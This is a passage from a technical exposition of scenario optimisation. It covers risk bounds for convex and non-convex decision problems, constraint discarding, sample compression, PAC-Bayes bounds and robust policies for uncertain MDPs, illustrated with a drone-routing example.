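The engineer may use any rule to choose which models to discard, including trial and error, as long as the final solution violates all *k* of them. If the drone engineer had decided beforehand to discard one model, dropping the storm would raise the bound from 2.9% to 3.4%, but the drone might then be able to fly on most days.

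The sum now extends to *k* + *d* − 1, so each discarded model counts as much as an adjustable number. The factor in front of the sum accounts for the freedom to choose which models to drop. The derivation starts with a group of *k* models fixed in advance and a design tuned on the others. If the design has risk *v*, all *k* models in the group violate it with probability *v*ᵏ. Combining this with the 2008 bound on the distribution of *v* limits the probability that discarding this group leads to a risk above ε. Adding these limits over all C(N, *k*) groups covers every selection rule and gives the theorem. With one adjustable number the factor is 1, which agrees with the formula for discarding the largest crash probabilities.

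Campi and Garatti fit a cubic curve to 2,000 random points and surround it with a strip, which gives five variables. The strip that contains every point is 6.08 wide, and at most 1.7% of new points will fall outside it. After they discard ten points, the width falls to 4.32 and the bound rises to 3.1%. With 90 discarded points, the strip is only 2.06 wide and the bound is 9.7%. They set β = 10⁻¹⁰ for each of ten values of *k*, the number of discarded points, so all ten bounds hold together with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. A user can therefore compare the strips before choosing one.

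The 90 discarded points make up 4.5% of the sample, less than half the guaranteed risk bound of 9.7%. This gap narrows as N grows, which is a reason to draw many models and discard some rather than draw few and keep them all. Campi and Garatti compare 15 samples with no discards to 552 samples with 93 discards in a problem with one variable. The probability that the risk exceeds 20% is the same in both cases. With 15 samples, the risk is usually far below 20%, so the solution is more cautious than necessary. With 552 samples, the risk is usually close to 20%, and the objective value is lower.

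The factor can be large, about three million for the strip with 90 discards. Campi and Garatti prove that no bound valid for every selection rule can be smaller than the binomial sum without the factor, but they leave open whether any practical rule achieves that sum.

*On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2023) gives a rule for discarding samples that removes the factor. The rule solves the program, discards the support samples, solves it again and repeats. If there are fewer than *d* support samples, it fills the batch up to *d* from the remaining samples in a fixed order. The rule therefore determines which samples are discarded, and a unique group of *k* + *d* samples reproduces the whole sequence of solutions. The factor disappears because this group replaces the *d* support samples in the 2008 proof.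 The only extra assumption is mild and excludes degenerate cases such as coinciding constraints. For 90 discards in the strip example, the bound would fall from 9.7% to about 8.4%.

The lower bound lets the user discard more samples at the same risk, but discarding in batches can reduce the cost less effectively. Romao and colleagues try both methods on a production problem with ten variables and 2,000 samples. Their batch method improves the result by about 4% when the permitted risk is 8%, but does not improve it when the permitted risk is 3% or less. It is much faster, since discarding 100 samples takes 11 optimisations, compared with 1,101 for a method that each time discards the sample whose removal reduces the cost most.

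The same three researchers extend the method to any number of discards in *Probabilistic feasibility guarantees for convex scenario programs* (2023). The new bound rounds the number up to the next multiple of *d*, so there is little reason to stop partway through a batch. One of their examples has 200 samples, 30 variables and 24 discards, with β = 10⁻⁶. Rounding 24 up to 30, as the theorem requires, gives a risk bound of about 0.46, which is lower than the 0.59 from the 2011 theorem. The article reports 0.29, which is the value for no discards. Cannon (2017) instead selects the samples at random, which allows tighter bounds than greedy or optimal selection.

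### Which policies are convex

Whether a control problem is convex can depend on how the engineer writes down the policy. Suppose gusts push the drone sideways off its path, and its distance from the path follows *y*ₜ₊₁ = *y*ₜ + *u*ₜ + *w*ₜ, where *u* is the correction and *w* the gust. A natural policy is to correct in proportion to the distance, *u*ₜ = −K*y*ₜ, with one adjustable number K. If the drone starts on the path and meets gusts of 1, 0 and −1.5 metres, its distance after the third gust is (1 − K)² − 1.5. With K = 0 or K = 2 it stays within 1 metre of the path, but with K = 1, halfway between them, it ends up 1.5 metres away. The set of K values that meet a 1-metre limit is therefore not convex.

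The problem becomes convex if the policy responds to past gusts instead of the distance. Each correction is then a constant plus a weighted sum of earlier gusts, and the drone's position is a linear function of the constants and weights. *Scenario Optimization for MPC* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2019) explains that this works for linear systems in general. The drone can work out past gusts from its own movements, and policies based on gusts produce the same set of possible behaviours as policies based on distance if the gains may change over time and the policy may use all past positions.

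This form has many more adjustable numbers. With three controls, three wind components and ten time steps, there are 30 constants and 405 weights. Since the required number of models grows with *d*, Campi and colleagues suggest restricting the policy, for example by letting it use only the most recent gusts. If the policy uses only the latest gust, the total falls from 435 to 111.

Reconstructing the gusts also requires a known model of how the drone responds to its controls, and only the gusts may differ from sample to sample. If each sample is a different system, the method generally fails because the reconstruction would differ between systems. The two-gain controller described above avoids this difficulty by measuring the disturbance directly.

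Choosing a policy for an MDP is usually not a convex problem either. Suppose the drone has to get round a pillar. One policy always goes right. It would fly into the pillar from the cell on the left, but it never enters that cell. Another policy always goes left and flies safely from there, so neither policy ever crashes. If we average the two policies in each cell, the drone goes left half the time, and from the left-hand cell it flies into the pillar half the time, so it crashes in a quarter of its flights. Over a longer flight, the crash probability contains products of the probabilities of many such choices.

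For a single known MDP, the standard way to avoid this is to choose how often the drone should be in each cell and take each action there, rather than the probability of each action given the cell. The crash probability is linear in these frequencies. But they depend on the wind as well as the policy, so each weather model has its own set, and requiring all the sets to come from one policy reintroduces the products.

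The mix of eleven flight plans is convex because the drone makes only one adjustable choice per day. With this setup, however, the engineer can't discover a route that isn't already on the list. A policy that chooses among six moves in each of 1,000 cells has 5,000 adjustable probabilities. Even if that problem were convex, the 2008 bound would be useless with 1,000 models because *d* would exceed N. Such policies need bounds that rely on neither convexity nor the number of variables. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) developed bounds of this kind.

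## Choosing among non-convex and neural policies

Without convexity, the number of adjustable quantities no longer limits how many sampled models can determine the solution. *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, 2018) gives an example with two variables and six constraints in which removing any one constraint changes the solution. In the paper's method, the engineer first chooses the policy, then counts how many sampled models are needed to determine it and calculates the risk bound from that count.

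### Support lists and complexity

Suppose the drone has four routes, A to D, ordered from fastest to slowest. The engineer picks the fastest one that meets the 1% crash limit in all 1,000 weather models. Route A exceeds the limit in models 12 and 340, route B exceeds it in models 340 and 555, and route C stays within it in every model, so the engineer picks C.

Model 340 alone would have led to the same choice, because it rules out both A and B. Models 12 and 555 would also have done so, but only together. The engineer would have chosen A with model 555 alone and B with model 12 alone.

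A support list is a group of sampled models that leads to the same policy as the full sample, where removing any model from the group would change the policy. Here model 340 forms one support list, and models 12 and 555 form another. The complexity is the size of the smallest support list, which is 1. The example has no support samples, because the choice stays at C whichever single model the engineer removes from the full sample. Counting support samples would therefore wrongly suggest that the data had no influence on the choice.

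### The 2018 bound

Let k be the size of a group of models that reproduces the policy. Campi and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − β, the risk is at most

ε(k) = 1 − (β / (N·C(N, k)))^(1/(N−k)),

with ε(N) = 1. The policies can be of any kind, and the rule for choosing one does not have to find the best. It only has to return a policy that meets the requirement in every sampled model.

The proof starts with one group of k models and the policy that the rule chooses from that group alone. If this policy has a risk above ε(k), it satisfies the constraints from all the other N − k models with probability below (1 − ε(k))ᴺ⁻ᵏ. The bound can fail at size k only if this happens for at least one of the C(N, k) possible groups. The formula for ε(k) makes these probability limits sum to β/N across the groups, and adding up the N values of k from 0 to N − 1 gives β.

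With N = 1,000, β = 10⁻⁵ and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of ten, and the bound is 7.05%. The bound is 1.15% for a fixed policy that passes every test and 2.9% for a convex problem with ten adjustable numbers. Most of the 7.05% comes from the factor C(N, k), which results from adding up the groups' failure probabilities as if their failures never overlapped. Without that factor, the bound would be about 1.8%.

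Campi and colleagues test the theorem on a control problem with whole-number inputs. They sample 1,000 versions of an uncertain system and choose eight successive inputs, each between −5 and 5, to bring the system close to a target state. An earlier theorem for such problems allows up to 511 support samples, which is too many for a useful bound. But three of the sampled systems are enough to reproduce the chosen inputs, so the risk is at most 3.9% with β = 10⁻⁶. In 100 repetitions of the experiment, the number of systems needed was always between 3 and 7, and the risk never exceeded its bound.

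### Sharper bounds and what they require

In 2022 Garatti and Campi used the complexity to bound the risk from below as well as from above. Their bounds come from the two solutions *t* of the equation

C(N, k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ = (β/2N) Σᵢ C(i, k) tⁱ⁻ᵏ + (β/6N) Σⱼ C(j, k) tʲ⁻ᵏ,

where *i* runs from k to N − 1 and *j* from N + 1 to 4N. The upper bound on the risk is 1 minus the smaller solution. The lower bound is 1 minus the larger solution, or zero if that is negative.

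These two-sided bounds require non-degeneracy, which means that the sample has exactly one support list with probability 1. Convex problems usually meet this condition. The four-route example is degenerate because it has two support lists. Garatti and Campi (2024) point out in *Non-convex scenario optimization* that degeneracy is the norm in non-convex problems.

Their 2024 theorem keeps an upper bound without requiring non-degeneracy. The bound is 1 − *t*, where *t* is the solution between 0 and 1 of

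C(N, k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ = (β/N) Σᵢ C(i, k) tⁱ⁻ᵏ, with i from k to N − 1.

The theorem instead requires the rule for choosing a policy to be consistent. The order of the models must not affect the choice. Adding models in which the chosen policy meets the requirement must leave the choice unchanged, and adding a model in which that policy fails must change it. Any rule that picks the best policy among those that meet the requirement in every sampled model, with a fixed way of breaking ties, satisfies these conditions. The lower bound on the risk, however, requires non-degeneracy.

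The table gives the bounds for N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁵.

| Complexity k | 2018 upper bound | 2024 upper bound | Two-sided bounds, non-degenerate problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0 to 1.5% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 2.2% | 0 to 2.3% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 3.5% | 0 to 3.6% |
| 50 | 20.2% | 9.3% | 2.2% to 9.5% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 15.6% | 5.7% to 15.8% |

At a complexity of 10, consistency thus halves the bound. Garatti and Campi tested the theorem by simulation on a non-convex problem whose constraints are shaped like an upside-down V. In 500 runs with 400 constraints each, the complexity ranged from 1 to 9 and the true risk was always below the bound.

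Garatti and Campi show that replacing *d* with the complexity in the 2008 formula can give an invalid bound, even if the complexity has a known maximum. In their counterexample, the complexity never exceeds 2. With two samples, the risk is 0 in half of all draws and 100% in the other half, whereas the 2008 formula with *d* = 2 would imply that the risk is at most 99% in at least 98% of draws. The lower bound of 2.9% that this substitution would give for k = 10 is therefore not guaranteed.

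Counting can also help in convex problems. The bound falls from 2.9% to 2.2% if three weather models are enough to reproduce the drone's mix of eleven flight plans, but rises to 3.5% if it takes ten. The engineer should therefore decide in advance which theorem to use, or divide β between them. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-source toolbox that solves convex scenario programs and reports such bounds. The toolbox tests for degeneracy but can't check samples that haven't been drawn, so the user has to judge whether the smaller bound applies.

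### Adding requirements

An operator may ask about a property that wasn't used to choose the policy. For example, a policy chosen with a 1% crash limit may have complexity 10, and the operator may want to know how often its crash probability exceeds 0.5%. Carè and colleagues prove that the engineer can answer from the same data. The engineer adds every sampled model in which the policy fails the new test to the support list, and uses the length of the combined list as the complexity. If the crash probability exceeds 0.5% in 15 of the 1,000 models, the list has at most 25 entries, and the bound on how often this happens is 5.9%. The theorem covers a property specified independently of the sample, so the operator should not use the 1,000 results to pick the limit.

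If an engineer tests several requirements on the same set of models, they can count a model as a failure when the policy breaks any of them. This doesn't work when each requirement has its own data, such as wind records for the crash limit and separate records of radio interference for the control link. Bounding each risk separately and adding the results is valid but loose, since ten bounds of 3.5% add up to 35%. Garatti, Falsone and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making*, bound the risks jointly. Their analysis rules out some of the worst combinations that separate bounds allow, and it can still give a useful guarantee as the number of requirements grows without limit.

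### Compression and VC dimension

Machine-learning theorists call the idea behind support lists sample compression, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1986. A learning algorithm compresses its data if a small part of the data is enough to reconstruct its output. The sharpest results are for "preferent" compression, in which an algorithm that selects a group from the full data must select the same group from any smaller data set that still contains it. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, give a short counting proof of the bound for such algorithms, which uses the same equation as the 2024 theorem. They also construct examples in which the probability of a false bound comes as close to β as one likes, so any tighter bound has to use more than the preference property.

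An older approach measures the whole collection of policies the engineer might have chosen. Each policy divides the possible weather models into those it passes and those it fails. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of weather models that the available policies can divide in every possible way. If this dimension is finite, enough samples will guarantee a low risk for any policy in the collection that passes all the tests.

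Measuring the whole collection of policies can give a weak bound, even when the collection is finite. With M policies, the engineer can divide β equally among them and solve M(1 − ε)ᴺ = β for ε. A policy that picks one of six moves in each of 1,000 cells is one of 6¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, so with N = 1,000 sampled models the bound is about 83%. If ten of those models are enough to reproduce the chosen policy, the 2024 theorem gives a bound of 3.5%.

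Berger and Jungers (2025) prove in *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms* that neither a finite VC dimension nor a compression scheme of fixed size is necessary for a scenario decision rule to be learnable. A rule is learnable ("probably approximately correct", or PAC) if enough samples make its risk as small as desired, with any desired confidence and for any distribution. Earlier work had shown that either condition is sufficient for rules whose decisions satisfy every sample. For learning to sort objects into two classes, the analogous conditions are both sufficient and necessary.

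In one of their counterexamples, each sample forbids one whole number, and the rule returns 1 plus the sum of all the forbidden numbers. Every sample affects the sum, and no compression scheme of fixed size can reconstruct it. The rule is still learnable, because its answer is larger than every number the samples forbid. Its risk can therefore exceed 1% only if it returns a number that has a probability above 1% and never appeared. Fewer than 100 numbers can have a probability above 1%, and with 1,604 samples the chance that any of them never appears is below one in 100,000. Another of their rules has an infinite VC dimension, although two samples always suffice to reproduce its decision. They leave open whether every learnable rule that also satisfies a stability condition has a compression scheme in the ordinary sense.

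A policy that depends on all 1,000 weather models may therefore still be safe on new days, but the engineer needs another way to show it. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (Lauer, 2023) provides a bound based on the margin by which a policy passes each test. The bound holds for every policy in the collection at once, so the engineer doesn't have to find the best policy or a support list. But it is loose for small samples. With 1,000 models and β = 10⁻⁵, the confidence term alone adds 7.6 percentage points to the basic version of the bound.

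### Why neural policies are difficult

To find a support list, Campi and colleagues suggest removing the models one at a time, repeating the whole optimisation after each removal, and leaving a model out for good if the solution stays the same. For a neural network, this means 1,000 training runs, which would take about six weeks at an hour each.

The result would probably be useless anyway, because standard training adjusts the network's weights a little for every model, so leaving out almost any model gives slightly different weights. The support list then contains all 1,000 models, and the bound is 100%. The retrained network might be just as safe, but the theorem requires the same policy. Standard training also tends to break the consistency conditions, because the weights change even when the engineer adds models that the policy already handles well.

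Finding the smallest support list can be a hard combinatorial problem even without neural networks, as Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*. In a convex problem, one can usually search just the constraints that the solution barely satisfies, but in a non-convex problem other constraints may matter too. A longer list than necessary still gives a valid but weaker bound.

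For problems in which the uncertainty affects only the limits, Gallo and colleagues avoid the search. For example, each flight plan might use a known amount of battery power on each of ten legs, while the day's temperature determines how much is available for each leg. The strictest limit for each leg comes from one sampled day, so at most ten days determine which plans are allowed. The convex theorem with *d* = 10 then limits the risk of any allowed plan to at most 2.9%, even if the engineer found the plan with a poor search method. The drone's crash probability doesn't have this structure, because it depends on the weather and the policy together.

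### Testing on fresh models

The simplest way to certify a neural policy is to test it on models kept out of training, which works for any architecture or training method. If the engineer trains the network on 500 models and it passes on another 500, the risk is at most 2.3% with β = 10⁻⁵. If it fails on five of the test models, the bound is about 4.4%.

Splitting the sampled models between training and testing leaves fewer for each. Training on fewer models tends to produce a worse policy, and testing on fewer gives a looser bound. This hardly matters if a simulator can easily generate new models, and in that case a fresh test is hard to improve on. With real weather records, the network can't learn from the days in the test set. An engineer who retrains the network after seeing its failures also needs another fresh test set, and has to divide β among the attempts.

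### Training by compression

Pick-to-Learn uses all the data for both training and certification. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) sets out the basic procedure, and *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) extends it to control. The engineer tests an initial policy on all the models, adds the one it handles worst to a training set, and trains the policy on that set alone. The cycle repeats until the policy passes on every model outside the training set.

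For the drone, the worst model is the one with the highest crash probability. If the engineer ran the procedure again on only the selected models, it would select the same ones in the same order, because the models left out were never the worst. The procedure therefore turns any training algorithm into a preferent compression scheme, and the size of the training set replaces the complexity. The risk is at most 3.5% if ten of the 1,000 weather models are enough, and at most 15.6% if 100 are needed.

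The method works best when the policy can learn most of what it needs from a few difficult models. It requires repeated training, though normally on small sets of models. Paccagnan and colleagues test it on four kinds of control problem and report that in many cases it produces better designs and bounds than common alternatives.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory avoids the question of which samples determined the policy by certifying a probability distribution over policies. Before seeing the data, the engineer chooses a distribution P₀, perhaps a bell curve for each weight of a network. Training then produces a new distribution P, and each time the system runs it draws a policy from P. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, apply the theory to robots that have to cope with new environments. Let Ĉ be the average cost of P in the sampled environments and C its expected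 cost in a new one, with costs between 0 and 1. With confidence 1 − β,

D(Ĉ‖C) ≤ [D(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/β)] / N.

On the right, D(P‖P₀) is the relative entropy, which is zero if training leaves the distribution unchanged and grows as P moves away from P₀. On the left, D is the relative entropy between two biased coin flips that come up "failure" with probabilities Ĉ and C. The bound is the largest C that satisfies the inequality. It loosens as training moves the distribution further from P₀, regardless of how many weights the network has.

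This method bounds the drone's risk if the cost is 1 when a policy violates the specification in a weather model and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 models, β = 10⁻⁵ and no violations in training, the bound is 1.55% if D(P‖P₀) is zero and 3.5% if it is 20. The bound applies to the average risk over policies drawn from P, so a particular network could have a higher risk.

In one experiment, Majumdar and colleagues simulate a wheeled robot that uses a depth sensor to steer among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. They choose a distribution P over 50 steering policies, starting from a uniform prior P₀, so D(P‖P₀) can't exceed ln 50, or about 3.9. The cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

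| Sampled environments | Bound on the collision rate, 99% confidence | Collision rate in 100,000 new environments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

More data hardly improves the robot, but it brings the bound much closer to the robot's true collision rate. With continuously adjustable policies and 100 environments, the bound is looser, at 22.4% compared with a true rate of about 7.5%.

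The same method works for a neural network that guides a robot arm. Majumdar and colleagues keep the pretrained image-processing layers fixed and learn a distribution over the weights of the last three layers. Training on 2,000 objects lets them guarantee an average success rate of 70.6% in grasping new ones. They also train obstacle-avoidance policies for a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. In real flights through new obstacle courses, the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This result is consistent with the guarantee, but 20 trials are far too few to confirm it.

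## One policy for every model, or a different policy for each

"The drone meets its specification on 99% of days" can mean two things. It can refer to one policy π that the drone flies every day:

P{θ : π satisfies φ in M[θ]} ≥ 1 − ε.

Or it can mean that on most days a suitable policy exists, possibly a different one each day:

P{θ : some policy satisfies φ in M[θ]} ≥ 1 − ε.

The second statement is an existential guarantee. An engineer can derive either statement from the same sampled models by counting failures, and the two look almost identical. The existential guarantee is always at least as easy to meet, because if π works on a given day, then some policy works that day.

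### Knowing the weather before take-off

Suppose a ridge divides the valley into a northern and a southern route, and the drone must reach its goal safely with probability at least 90%. (If the requirement only limited the probability of a crash, the existential question would be trivial, since the drone could stay on the ground on any day.) On half of all days the wind favours the northern route, which then succeeds with probability 95%, while the southern route succeeds with probability 70%. On the other days these probabilities are swapped.

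Each day there is a route that meets the 90% target, so the existential guarantee holds with ε = 0. An operator who doesn't know the wind has to use the same policy every day, and always taking the same route misses the target on half of all days. Tossing a coin between the routes is worse, because the success probability is then 82.5% every day, which is always below the target.

*Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) explains that an agent that cannot observe which environment it is in must take the same actions in all of them. A policy with memory can adapt slightly, because it can infer the wind from how far the drone has drifted. Schnitzer and colleagues note that the best single policy may need memory or randomisation for this reason. Rickard and colleagues warn that a policy with unlimited memory can overfit the sampled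 models.

A model checker tests the existential statement by computing, for each sampled model, the highest success probability that any policy can reach. It finds the best policy from that model's transition probabilities, so the operator can fly with that policy only if those probabilities are known in advance. Badings and colleagues state this assumption explicitly.

This assumption is stronger than it sounds, because the operator needs to know all the parameter values and can't get them by observing the current weather. The parameters describe how each kind of weather affects the drone in each zone of the valley, and how likely the weather is to change during the day. The model's state already records the current weather and the general wind direction, so any policy can react to both during the flight.

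An operator with an imperfect forecast can still get a guarantee by treating the whole routine, computing the best policy for the forecast and then flying it, as one policy. For each sampled model, the engineer simulates a forecast, computes the policy from it and checks that policy in the sampled model itself. The number of failures again follows a binomial distribution, so the bound for a policy fixed in advance applies and covers forecast errors.

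Model checkers can also compute the worst result over all policies instead of the best. Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, call a system vulnerable at a given parameter value if some policy breaks one of its requirements there. They analyse each requirement under its own worst-case policy. If, on 99% of days, no policy can break a requirement, then any single policy meets it on those days. Worst-case analysis suits a network protocol whose designer doesn't control the order of events, but it is useless for the drone, because there is always a policy that flies it into the rock.

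Using a different policy for each requirement is harmless when searching for weaknesses, but it can make a guarantee that a suitable policy exists misleading. One policy might deliver the payload on time and another might avoid the rocks, even though no single policy does both.

### The drone with 900 parameters

Badings and colleagues apply the existential guarantee to a drone model with 900 random parameters and about 10,000 states. The specification requires the drone to reach its goal safely with at least 90% probability. They compare three weather distributions. The first is uniform over the weather conditions in each zone, the second makes wind that pushes the drone north twice as likely as wind in other directions, and the third does the same for wind that pushes it west.

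They sample 5,000 models for each distribution. (They mention 1,000 in the text, but the width of the bounds fits the 5,000 given with the results.) Each figure in the table is a lower bound that holds with 99.99% confidence.

| Weather distribution | Days on which some policy meets the specification | Days on which no policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.906 | 0.054 |
| More northbound wind | 0.770 | 0.168 |
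| More westbound wind | 0.768 | 0.169 |

A designer can use these results to judge whether this drone, flown as well as possible, is good enough for this valley. If the operator needs it to work on 90% of days, it qualifies under uniform weather but not under the other two distributions.

The right-hand column also applies to single policies. If no policy works on at least 16.9% of days, then no single policy can have a risk below 16.9%. An engineer can check this before spending days searching for one robust policy. The left-hand column can't be used this way, because a single policy may do far worse than 0.768.

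Checking all 5,000 models and computing the bounds took 9.5 minutes on a 32-core computer, or about a tenth of a second per model. Recomputing the policy every morning would therefore take little computing time, and the hard part would be measuring 900 parameters.

The conference version, *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs*, also addresses whether a policy exists for each sampled model. Its drone model is larger, with 2,500 parameters and 266,880 states. The figures above use the corrected bound, not the one in that version.

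### Three ways to find a single policy

Rickard and colleagues look for one policy that the drone can fly without knowing the parameters. They sample N models and choose the policy π and the threshold λ together:

maximise λ subject to sπ(θᵢ) ≥ λ for i = 1, …, N,

where sπ(θ) is the probability that π succeeds in the model with parameters θ. The threshold λ is thus the success probability in the worst sampled model, and the risk is the probability that π falls below λ in a new one. They try three routes to a solution. Each route uses a different kind of policy and needs its own way of counting support samples.

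The first route merges the N models into one interval MDP. Each transition's interval runs from the lowest to the highest probability across the sampled models. A standard algorithm then finds the policy with the best worst case over all values in the intervals. This policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state.

Merging is conservative because it discards information about which probabilities occur together. Suppose the drone flies past rocks on its left for five steps and then past rocks on its right for five steps. In one sampled model, the wind pushes it left with probability 2% per step and never right. In the other, the wind pushes it right with probability 2% per step and never left. The drone succeeds with probability 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, in both models. In the merged model, each push can have any probability from 0 to 2%. In the worst case both are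 2%, so the success probability drops to 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, and the policy appears to miss a 90% target that it meets in every sampled model.

The pessimism also affects which policy the algorithm chooses. The chosen policy may send the drone on a long detour to avoid a combination of winds that never occurs, so the drone actually performs worse.

In this method, a support sample is any model with at least one transition probability at an end of its interval, since removing that model could narrow the interval. Rickard and colleagues insert the number of support samples into the 2018 bound, which allows degenerate problems. Suppose there are 200 models and 900 parameters, and the parameters vary independently and each set a different transition probability. There are then 1,800 interval ends, and the chance that a given model lies at none of them is about 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or one in 8,500. Nearly every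 model is therefore a support sample, and the risk bound is 1.

The second route treats the problem as a game between a policy player, who picks a deterministic policy, and an adversary, who picks a sampled model. The policy player's score is the probability that the policy succeeds in that model. Both may randomise, so the policy player's solution is a mixed policy, which draws one deterministic policy before each flight and follows it throughout. The mix of eleven flight plans described earlier is a mixed policy for a game in which only those eleven plans are available.

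In the ridge example, the policy player does best by choosing each route half the time, and the adversary does best by choosing each wind half the time. If the sample also contains a calm day on which both routes succeed with probability 97%, the adversary never picks it, and removing it would change nothing. The support samples are the models that the adversary picks with positive probability.

The game is a convex problem, like the choice of weights for the eleven flight plans, so a solver can find its true optimum. But the number of deterministic policies can make the problem too large to solve in time. A drone with six actions in each of 7,642 states has 6⁷⁶⁴² such policies, a number with 5,947 digits. The method ran out of time on every benchmark except a toy model with four states.

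**Climbing the worst case.** The third route uses behavioural policies, which choose an action at random in each state, with adjustable probabilities. The algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all actions. At each step it does the following:

1. It finds the sampled model in which the current policy has the lowest success probability.
2. It computes how that probability would change with each action probability. This is a subgradient of the worst-case value.
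3. It moves the policy a little in the direction of improvement and restores valid probabilities, with steps that shrink over time.

The method can handle the drone because it never has to list all policies. At the end, Rickard and colleagues count the models whose success probability equals λ as support samples. These models keep the worst-case success probability from being higher.

In one comparison on the toy model, the three routes reach similar thresholds, from 0.329 to 0.333. Their risk bounds differ much more because each route has a different number of support samples. The bound is 0.109 for the game, 0.155 for merging and 0.285 for the subgradient method.

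### What the drone results show

For the drone, Rickard and colleagues compare merging and subgradient ascent with the existential method of Badings and colleagues, using 200 sampled models and β = 10⁻⁵. The table gives the results for uniform weather. Observed risk is the share of new models in which the success probability falls below λ.

| Method | Threshold λ | Risk bound | Observed risk | Observed risk, parameters hidden | Computing time |
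|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.003 | 0.749 | 16 minutes |
| Merged intervals | 0.065 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 4 minutes |
| Subgradient ascent | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.077 | 0.089 | 24 hours |

The thresholds are not comparable with the 90% specification above, because each is a worst case over 200 models and this version of the drone model also discounts later outcomes.

The existential method gives a better threshold and a lower risk bound, but the bound applies only when the operator knows the parameters. Its value, 0.056, is the zero-failure bound 1 − β^(1/N), because only one number, λ, has to be chosen. To see what happens when the operator doesn't know the parameters, Rickard and colleagues computed the best policy for one randomly drawn model and tested it on another. The policy fell below the threshold in 74.9% of cases, more than thirteen times the bound.

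The test is harsh, since it is like flying the drone with a forecast for an unrelated day. Its effect on risk depends on the problem. In one benchmark, a protocol for reaching agreement among several processes, the observed risk with hidden parameters is only 0.008, because a policy that is best for one parameter value is nearly best for the others. In the drone problem, by contrast, the best route depends on the wind.

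Subgradient ascent produces a policy that needs no forecast, but the threshold is about a third lower. Hiding the parameters makes no real difference because the policy never used them, and the small gap between 0.077 and 0.089 is sampling noise. The bound is also much looser. At 0.245, it corresponds to about 20 support samples out of 200, compared with one for the existential method.

The other wind distributions show the same pattern. With more westbound wind, subgradient ascent reaches a threshold of 0.102 with a risk bound of 0.440, and with more northbound wind it reaches 0.444 with a bound of 0.163. The existential thresholds are 0.198 and 0.564, respectively, and the observed risks with hidden parameters are 0.802 and 0.755.

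The merged model gives the lowest threshold, 0.065, and no guarantee. The policy did worse than that threshold in 1.5% of new models, so the low value is not just the result of a conservative calculation.

### When the ascent misses the best policy

The bound of 0.245 comes from the two-sided theorem of Garatti and Campi, which Rickard and colleagues state for a non-degenerate problem with a unique optimal solution. The argument works only if subgradient ascent finds that optimum. Rickard and colleagues leave the proof of convergence to later work and offer two plots instead. In the first, for a small test model, the threshold comes very close to the optimum computed from the game. The second is for the drone, where the optimum is unknown, so they plot the distance to the run's own final value. That distance would shrink wherever the run settled, so the plot is weak evidence that the run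 reached the optimum.

Later work has largely answered the question, unfavourably. In a single MDP, gradient methods reach the best policy if every state has some chance of being the starting state. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail with only two models. Its example has three states and two actions, and the aim is to minimise the worst-case cost. Always taking the first action gives a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking the second gives 0.505. But every small change to the second policy raises its worst-case cost, so a subgradient method that starts there with small steps gets stuck. The example refutes convergence claims in two earlier papers.

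The trap arises because a change that improves the policy in one worst-case model makes it worse in another. Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy for a finite list of models is NP-hard, so no other efficient algorithm can avoid the difficulty in general unless P = NP. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, total costs lie between 0 and 10, and it is NP-hard to find a policy whose worst-case cost is within 3.6 of the lowest possible.

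They also prove that the method converges under either of two conditions, again assuming that every state can be the starting state. The first is that each policy has only one worst-case set of transition probabilities. The drone fails this condition if about 20 models really tie for the worst result at the end of the run. The second is that one of each policy's worst-case models makes every action in every state cost at least as much as the other worst-case models do. Interval MDPs satisfy this condition because their worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action, but a list of weather models generally doesn't. Merging the models would therefore restore convergence, but it would also introduce the pessimism described above.

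This does not prove that the drone's policy is poor. The ascent started from equal action probabilities, not from a point where it is known to get stuck, and the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the ascent did stop short of the optimum, the threshold is lower than necessary. More seriously, the count of support samples may be too small.

Suppose that one stormy model has the worst result early in the run and pushes the policy towards the left side of a pillar. The policy settles there, but without that model it would have settled on the right. By the end, the stormy model is no longer among the worst, so a count of the models that tie at the end leaves it out even though it helped determine the policy. The observed risk of 0.077 is well below the bound of 0.245, so there is no sign that the bound failed in this experiment, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it holds.

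### Guarantees that do not need the optimum

One fix is to record every model that determines a step of the ascent. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) does this for a related problem, in which a neural network learns a safety certificate from sampled trajectories. Whenever the algorithm follows the subgradient of the worst sample, it adds that sample to a list, and the final list is a compression set.

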